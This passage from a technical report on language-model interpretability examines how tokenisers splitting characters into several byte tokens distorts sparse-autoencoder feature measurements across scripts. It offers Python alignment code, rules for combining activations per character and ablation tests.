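| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as English. This comparison favours English and Russian because the features had to fire in those languages to be selected, so the paper treats the gap as an upper limit. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer, since neither was used for selection. Their miss rates are almost equal at layer 16, but by layer 53 the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate. Labels from a second language model gave a ratio of 1.36.

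A miss doesn't always mean the feature failed to recognise the topic. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labelled topic was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, something the label didn't describe must have made the feature fire on the English and Russian versions.

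For the differences between languages, Karne suggests training data as the explanation. English accounts for 40–45% of pages in recent Common Crawl snapshots, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Within Serbian, an estimate from 2016 puts the ratio of Latin to Cyrillic at about 70:30. (The smaller Serbian study had assumed that the two scripts were about equally common.) Miss rates rise in the order this would predict, but tokens per word rise in the same order:

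| | English | Russian | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean miss rate | 10.1% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 26.1% |
| Tokens per word | 1.24 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.26 |

This is expected, because a tokeniser learns fewer merges for text that is rare in its own training data. The ordering therefore can't show which of the two is responsible. The paper's tokenisation check doesn't settle this, because it relates token counts to feature overlap, not to miss rates.

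The change with depth is some evidence against the simplest token explanation, that Cyrillic words are harder to assemble because they are split into more pieces. In the experiments on split English words, models finished putting the pieces together within the first 30% of their layers. If assembly were the problem, the gap between the Serbian scripts should probably have appeared by layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, about a quarter of the way through, but the scripts are nearly equal there. Tokenization could still contribute to a gap in late layers, because those layers prepare the next token, and the tokens they have to predict differ between the scripts.

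### Three explanations for a script effect

When a feature behaves differently in two scripts, there are three main explanations:

- **Different tokens.** The tokeniser cuts one script into more pieces, which changes the measurements and possibly also how the model processes the text.
- **Different training data.** The model has seen less text in one script and has learned to handle it less well.
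- **Different representations.** The model uses separate features for the two scripts, even when the cuts and the amount of training text are the same.

A model receives token numbers, not letter shapes, so nothing inherent to Cyrillic can make it harder than Latin. If features consistently miss Cyrillic more often, the cause must be how the tokeniser splits it, how much of it was in the training data, or which other languages share its tokens. Separate representations could explain why two scripts activate different features, but not why features miss one script more often.

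The existing Serbian data allow a simple first test. Some of the 300 sentence pairs should have equal or nearly equal token counts in both scripts. If the miss rate for Cyrillic is still higher in those pairs, the number of tokens can't be the main cause. The test is easy to run because the dataset and code are public, but it can't separate the effects of training data from those of representation.

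Splitting the same text into tokens in different ways would test the effect of tokenization without changing the script. But a model has rarely seen the unusual splits in training, so any difference in its features could come from their unfamiliarity instead.

Training small models from scratch would separate all three explanations. Because Serbian converts letter by letter, a researcher could build a vocabulary in which every Latin token has a Cyrillic counterpart, so that the cuts fall in the same places. The Latin pairs "lj", "nj" and "dž" would have to stay together, since each corresponds to a single Cyrillic letter. The researcher could then vary the amount of text in each script and measure the overlap between features:

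| Cuts | Training text, Latin to Cyrillic | If tokens are the cause | If training data is the cause | If representations are separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 70:30 | Low overlap | Low overlap | Low overlap |
| Matched | 70:30 | High overlap | Low overlap | Low overlap |
| Matched | 50:50 | High overlap | High overlap | Low overlap |

All three explanations predict the same result for the first row, which resembles released models, so only the other two rows can distinguish between them. Several causes may contribute, in which case the overlap would rise in steps from one row to the next.

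Testing how splitting characters affects features would require two models trained on the same text, one whose tokeniser splits characters and one whose tokeniser rarely does. Meister's byte-level and SCRIPT models come close to this. Training SAEs on both and comparing their features for a heavily split script would show how much of the script's effect on features disappears when its characters are kept whole.

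## How to correct for split characters

Most of the errors described so far come from treating a token as if it were a character. Analysts can avoid many of them in existing models, without waiting for tokenisers that use constrained merging. They need to identify which characters each token belongs to, then decide how to combine the activations of a character's tokens.

### Matching tokens to characters

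The matching takes five steps:

1. Take the raw bytes of each token from the vocabulary, not its printed form.
2. Add up the lengths to get each token's start and end position in bytes.
3. Join all the bytes and decode the whole text once.
4. Work out which bytes each character occupies, and list the characters that each token overlaps.
5. Label each token according to which part of a character it contains.

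Suppose a token runs from byte s up to, but not including, byte e, and a character runs from S to E. They overlap if s < E and S < e. The label depends on two comparisons:

| The token contains | Condition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole character | s ≤ S and E ≤ e | Whole |
| Its first byte but not its last | s ≤ S and e < E | First |
| Neither its first nor its last byte | S < s and e < E | Middle |
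| Its last byte but not its first | S < s and E ≤ e | Last |

A token that overlaps two or more characters, at least one of them incomplete, is also a crossing token.

As an example, take a string with four characters: "a", a space, ث and ண. They occupy bytes 0–1, 1–2, 2–4 and 4–7. The cuts below are invented so that every label occurs at least once:

| Token | Position | Characters it overlaps | Label |
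|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0–1 | a | Whole |
| 20 D8 | 1–3 | All of the space, start of ث | Crossing |
| AB | 3–4 | ث | Last |
| E0 | 4–5 | ண | First |
| AE | 5–6 | ண | Middle |
| A3 | 6–7 | ண | Last |

In Python, the whole procedure is short:

```python
LABEL = {(True, True): "whole", (True, False): "first",
         (False, False): "middle", (False, True): "last"}

def align(tokens):                        # a list of byte strings
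    text = b"".join(tokens).decode("utf-8")
    chars, pos = [], 0
    for c in text:
        size = len(c.encode("utf-8"))
        chars.append((c, pos, pos + size))
        pos += size
    result, s = [], 0
    for t in tokens:
        e = s + len(t)
        result.append([(c, LABEL[s <= S, E <= e])
                       for c, S, E in chars if s < E and S < e])
        s = e
    return result
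```

The bytes of separate tokens have to be joined before they are decoded into text. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024) proves that joining these bytes always gives the bytes of the whole sequence. Decoding each token separately and then joining the text doesn't always give the text of the whole sequence, as the example of अ showed.

Firestone and colleagues show a practical benefit of working with bytes. Their tool SynCode, which forces a model's output to follow a grammar, crashed on all 100 examples of an emoji task when it processed characters and on none when it processed bytes.

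Existing software covers most of the first four steps. OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, has a function that returns the bytes of each token (copy of the source code in Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*). TensorFlow's *tf.strings.unicode_decode_with_offsets* returns the starting byte of every character. The labels in step 5 are a recommendation. Bricken and colleagues distinguish first and last tokens when they discuss individual features, but their proxy doesn't make that distinction.

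### Where the matching goes wrong

Tokeniser libraries often report a position in the text for each token, called an offset, and it is tempting to use that instead of the bytes. In tiktoken, the offset is the number of the first character that has any bytes in the token, counting from zero. Debian's *test_offsets.py*, a copy of tiktoken's own tests, includes the Tamil phrase நடிகர் சூர்யா ("actor Surya"). Two neighbouring tokens in it are:

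| Token | Contents | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| E0 AE BF E0 AE | All of ி and the start of க | 2 |
| 95 | End of க | 3 |

This token contains only part of க, whose first two bytes are in the previous token, although the token appears to contain two whole characters if you look only at the offsets.

Another test string consists of a space, Ġ and the Chinese character 除. It becomes two tokens with offsets 0 and 1. The second token contains the end of Ġ and all of 除, so no offset points to 除, which is character 2. If a feature responded to 除, a reader relying on the offsets would conclude that it responded to Ġ.

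Hugging Face's widely used library can give both ends of a token's range, according to its *Tokenizers documentation*. This is more informative, but several tokens can still share a range. A forum user reports in *Bug in Offset generation for Rupee symbol* that all three tokens of ₹ have the range 0 to 1. That is arguably correct, since they belong to one character, but it breaks any program that expects each token to have its own range.

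The same library can also count offsets in different units. In *Token Offsets in Rust vs. Python*, one emoji has the range 26–27 in Python and 26–30 in Rust, probably because Python counts characters and Rust counts bytes. Code that uses offsets may also stop working after an update. Hugging Face's *Encoding*, a reference page for version 1.0 of the library, lists offsets among the attributes not yet available in the first release candidate. Computing positions from bytes avoids all of these problems.

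Some tokenisers change the text before splitting it. Hugging Face's *Components* lists lowercasing and Unicode normalisation, the second of which can turn ö from one character of two bytes into two characters totalling three bytes. The library tracks how the new text corresponds to the old, but analysing the text decoded from the tokens is simpler, because that is what the model received. A byte-level tokeniser may also put a space before the first word, which shifts every later position by one byte. This is the default in Hugging Face's *Pre-tokenizers*.

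Special tokens, such as the marker for the end of a document, don't represent any part of the text, but in tiktoken's tests this marker takes up 13 characters, the length of its written name. The model still has activations at these tokens, so the analyst should keep them in the list but give each one an empty byte range.

When an excerpt starts or ends inside a character, strict decoding fails and tiktoken's offset function stops with an error. For example, cutting the Sanskrit word from Firestone and colleagues after its fifth token splits न between the two parts, and decoding them separately loses the letter.

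When characters are split into several tokens, short excerpts often begin or end partway through a character. Bricken and colleagues, for example, tested automatic labels on excerpts of nine tokens. If every character takes two tokens, an excerpt of that length must cut at least one character. It is best to match tokens to characters in the whole document before dividing it into excerpts.

An analyst studying model-generated text should save the token IDs from the original run, because the activations correspond to those tokens. A user points out in *Return_offsets_mapping when decoding* that decoding tokens and encoding the text again doesn't always give the same tokens.

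A token can contain a genuine replacement character (�), so searching for � does not reliably find partial tokens. For this reason, Docs.rs' *dynamo-llm 1.1.0*, the source code of a library for running language models, tries strict decoding first.

### One value per character

Once the tokens have labels, the analyst can combine the activations of each character's tokens. For ண, which takes three tokens in the example, the table shows the combined activations of three features that behave differently, plus the false-alarm rate for a feature that wrongly fires on 1% of tokens.

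| Rule | Fires on last token (0, 0, 6) | Fires on every token (6, 6, 6) | Fires on first token (6, 0, 0) | False alarms per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1% |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3% |
| Sum | 6 | 18 | 6 | 3% |

The last-token rule suits features that activate only once the character is complete, such as A/1/3450, the Arabic script feature in the one-layer model. It misses first-token features such as A/1/3399 entirely, as well as activations that occur early because the context already makes the character likely.

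The maximum finds an activation on any of the tokens, but it also gives false alarms more chances to occur. If they are independent and have probability p at each token, the probability of at least one in k tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each token has a false alarm rate of p = 0.01 and a character has k = 3 tokens, taking the maximum over the tokens gives a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3% per character, assuming false alarms are independent. Correlated false alarms would raise the rate by less. A script with one token per character would have a rate of 1%, so the maximum can create a difference between scripts even when the feature behaves the same way on every token. Raising the threshold until only 0.33% of tokens give a false alarm would bring the rate back to about 1% per character, but it would also remove some correct weak activations.

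The sum of a feature's activations over a character's tokens is useful for measuring the feature's total activity. Using it to measure how strongly the feature responds to the character assumes that each token contributes something new. A feature that stays on at a constant level throughout Tamil text would have a sum three times as large for a three-token character as for a one-token character.

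A fourth possibility is to combine several features. For Arabic, one could count a character as detected if A/1/3450 fires on its last token or A/1/3399 fires on its first. This measures whether the features together cover the script, which may be a more interesting question than how good A/1/3450 is by itself.

Each feature added to a combination brings its own false alarms. With 4,096 features to choose from, some combination can easily match one text by chance, so the analyst should choose the features on one set of texts and test them on another. Different features can have activations on different scales, so it is safer to combine yes-or-no values for whether each feature is active than to add the activations.

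For a feature that supposedly detects characters or a script, the activation on each character's last token is a reasonable default, with the maximum across the character's tokens as a check. If the two values lead to different conclusions, the analyst has to look at the individual tokens. A feature for whole words may fire only at the end of a word, so the analyst should combine its activations per word. These are only recommendations, since no study appears to have compared the rules on split characters.

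Crossing tokens don't fit any of the rules well. An activation on 20 D8 may be due to the space or to the start of ث, and dividing it between them would be arbitrary. One solution is to group tokens into what I will call spans, the shortest runs of tokens that begin and end at character boundaries.

In the example string, the spans are "a", the space with ث, and ண. A token that holds several whole letters, such as "pick", is also one span and counts once. Chatbot software uses the same grouping when it holds text back until the newest character is complete. However, spans can become long in scripts such as Thai, where one wrong cut often leads to another.

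### Repaired proxies and displays

The original proxy can mark the second half of the Russian letter Ы as Arabic. A repaired proxy gives each token the script of the character it belongs to. The byte AB then counts as Arabic in ث and as Cyrillic in Ы. Spaces and shared punctuation should form a separate group, as should crossing tokens.

The analyst then scores the feature where characters end and reports first tokens separately. Take the earlier invented text of 100 Arabic characters, 40 of which are split in two, and add a companion feature that fires on first tokens:

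| Tokens | Number | Main feature fires | Companion fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole characters | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Last tokens | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| First tokens | 40 | 0 | 40 |

This correction raises the main feature's recall from 0.71 to 1.00 (100 out of 100). For precision, an activation on any token of an Arabic character counts as correct. The row for first tokens is still necessary, because without it a reader might assume that the main feature is active on every token of Arabic text.

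Judging tokens in context has a published precedent in Bricken and colleagues' DNA proxy, which always uses groups of at least two tokens because a token such as CAT can be part of a DNA sequence or an ordinary word. Labelling tokens by character and reporting first tokens separately are this report's own recommendations.

A display can use the same information. For a feature that responds to non-Latin scripts, it might show the example string like this:

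| Text | Tokens | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| a | 61 | 0 |
| Space and ث | 20 D8 / AB | 0 / 5 |
| ண | E0 / AE / A3 | 0 / 0 / 4 |

A display can show both the letter and the token that activates the feature. Firestone and colleagues print characters above their hexadecimal bytes and mark the token boundaries, but don't show activations. Bricken and colleagues' online tool shows all the features active on each token of 25 texts, which makes it easier to notice features that activate alternately.

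Prompts for automatic labelling could use the same format. A labeller that receives "A3, last token of ண" might describe the feature correctly, and a simulator could tell the first token of a character from the last. Whether this improves labels is untested.

### Telling a tokenisation effect from a real gap

Better scores don't explain why a feature misses something. The first check is to sort the misses by label. If the feature misses whole characters as often as split ones, splitting is probably not the cause. A/1/3450's failure to fire on the prefix ال ("al-") is a miss of this kind. If nearly all the misses are on first tokens, three further tests can help:

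| Test | Result that points to splitting | Result that points to a real gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a companion feature | Another feature covers the missed first tokens | No feature covers them | Published for Arabic |
| Remove the companion on first tokens | The correct last token becomes less likely | Little changes | Published method, new application |
| Compare a character whole and split | The feature fires on the whole character and the last piece, but not the first | The feature misses the whole character too | Recommendation for characters |

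For the first test, the analyst collects the first tokens on which the main feature is off and lists the other features active there. Bricken and colleagues found that another feature often explained the gaps in a main feature's activity. But finding a companion for D8 is not strong evidence by itself, since SAEs tend to learn features for common tokens even in a model with shuffled weights. Not finding one is also inconclusive, because several features may fill that role together, or the SAE may fail to capture it.

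The second test measures whether the model uses the companion to complete the letter. Take a text in which the tokeniser splits ث by itself, set A/1/3399 to zero at D8, and record the probability of AB before and after. It helps to divide this probability into two parts:

$$\log P(\text{AB}) = \log P(\text{continuation}) + \log P(\text{AB} \mid \text{continuation})$$

All the probabilities here are for the position after D8. The first part is the probability that the next token starts with any continuation byte. The second is the probability of AB among those tokens. Suppose the test gives these invented results:

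| | Any continuation byte | AB | AB as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.98 | 0.196 | 20% |
| After, case 1 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 20% |
| After, case 2 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 10% |

In case 1, the feature helps the model predict that the character must continue, but not which letter it is. In case 2, the feature helps it choose the letter. Removing other features with similar activations at D8 would show whether the effect is specific to this feature.

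Bricken and colleagues ablate a feature by setting it to zero throughout the text. This causes no confusion in their one-layer model, since a feature at one token affects only the prediction made at that token. In deeper models, a change at one token can affect later ones, so the analyst should remove the feature only at the D8 token.

The third test uses a character that has its own token, such as the Cyrillic Г in Qwen3. The experimenter replaces that token with the two byte tokens D0 and 93 and changes nothing else. The text stays the same, so any difference in the feature must come from the tokens.

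The difficulty is that the model has almost never seen Г in this form. Geng and colleagues call a token sequence improper if the tokeniser would not produce it. For example, GPT-2 has a single token for "aaaa", but many other token sequences decode to the same text. To detect improper sequences, they break the tokens down into bytes and apply the merges again.

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* that trained models give forced splits very low probability. The model has learned that 93 doesn't follow the token D0, because the tokeniser would have merged them. Forced splits are therefore unsuitable for the ablation test, which depends on the probability of the last token.

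A forced split is therefore easier to interpret when the feature still fires on 93, which shows that it can detect the character from its pieces. If the feature stays off, the cause may be the split or just the unfamiliar input. The SAE has not been trained on such input either, so the analyst should check whether it reconstructs the activations about as well as usual. When English words were split by hand, models put some back together much better than others, so it is worth testing many characters, including some that the tokeniser splits naturally.

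### What combining activations can hide

One objection to combining the activations of a character's tokens is that it treats a real difference between them as a measurement problem. The model has different things to predict after the first token and after the last, so the difference is part of how the model works.

The objection is right about questions of mechanism, because taking the maximum for each character hides the different roles of features. In the invented text with 40 split characters, the main feature and its companion never fire on the same token, but once we take the maximum, both fire on the same 40 characters. An analyst who saw only the combined values might discard one feature as a duplicate.

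Script features should be scored by character rather than by token. A feature that activates only on the last token of each Arabic letter can still respond to every letter, but scoring by token would count the letter's other tokens as misses. Keeping the activation and label of every token makes it possible to calculate combined values for each character when needed. Ablations and other interventions should always use the individual tokens, because a combined value doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

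### Letters built from several characters

What a reader sees as one letter can consist of several code points. Unicode's term for such a unit is a grapheme cluster. In Tamil, ண் is one cluster but two characters, the consonant ண and the sign ் that cancels its vowel. The phrase "actor Surya" from tiktoken's tests has 19 tokens, 13 characters and 8 clusters, including the space. If a feature fired once for each of the seven visible letters, the rate would depend heavily on the unit:

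| Unit | Number in the phrase | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 19 | 37% |
| Characters | 13 | 54% |
| Grapheme clusters | 8 | 88% |

The analyst should match tokens to characters first and then group the characters into clusters. Standard software libraries can do the grouping, but the rules change between Unicode versions. The Sanskrit word अग्निमीळे has nine characters, which older rules group into five clusters. The rules since Unicode 15.1 (2023) keep ग्नि together, which gives four. An analyst who publishes a comparison should therefore state which Unicode version they used.

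The last-token rule also works less well for clusters. When ண is split into E0 AE and A3, the consonant is complete at A3, but the cluster ண் ends two or more bytes later. A feature for the consonant can fire at A3 and be inactive by the end of the cluster. Taking the maximum over the cluster's tokens would catch that activation, but more tokens per unit also means more false positives. Single characters are the better unit for features that respond to a consonant or a vowel sign, while clusters suit features that respond to a complete syllable or letter.

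### Probabilities for bytes and characters

The ablation test uses the probability of a token, which depends on the tokeniser. For example, GPT-2 has a token for the Arabic letter ت (bytes D8 AA), so a model trained on GPT-2's tokens should give AA almost no probability after the token D8, even though ت is a common letter. The token D8 carries more information than the byte D8 would, because it also rules out letters that have their own tokens.

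Phan and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy tokenisation bias. Their simplest example is a language with two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of A, B and AA. The token A can never follow another token A, because the tokeniser would have merged them into AA, even though the letter A can often follow another A in the text.

They also show how to calculate the probability of a piece of text from a model that predicts tokens. The method adds up the probabilities of all its cover encodings. These are the valid token sequences that contain the text, where the last token may continue past its end:

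$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{\mathbf{t}\,\in\,\text{cover}(\text{text})} P(\mathbf{t})$$

Consider Arabic text that has just reached a space, in a vocabulary that contains the token 20 D8. If someone gives the model the space as a separate token, the probability of D8 should be close to zero, since the tokeniser would have joined them. To get the true probability, one has to go back to the position before the space. Suppose that, at that position, tokens starting with a space have a total probability of 0.80, and those starting with 20 D8 account for 0.30 of this. If no token joins the space to the text before it, the probability that D8 follows the space is

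$$\frac{0.30}{0.80} = 0.375 .$$

The byte-level calculation makes it possible to measure how ablating a feature changes the probability of the letter ث. It includes the cases in which the model writes ث as two tokens, D8 and then AB, and those in which it writes a longer token that begins with ث, such as a token for a whole word. The token probabilities alone would cover only the two-token cases. The byte-level result would be easier to compare between a script whose characters are split and one whose characters are whole.

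Phan and colleagues tested the method on the models' output, not on features. It improved results by 18% on tasks where a model fills in missing code, and by up to 3.7% when they combined models with different vocabularies. Using it for SAE ablations is therefore a recommendation rather than a tested result. The calculation may need extra model runs, because different cover encodings can require different inputs, and each run has to include the ablation.

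The method corrects only the measurement of a feature's effect on the output. It can estimate how much a feature changes the probability of ث, but it can't divide an activation on the token 20 D8 between the space and the letter, because each activation belongs to a whole token.
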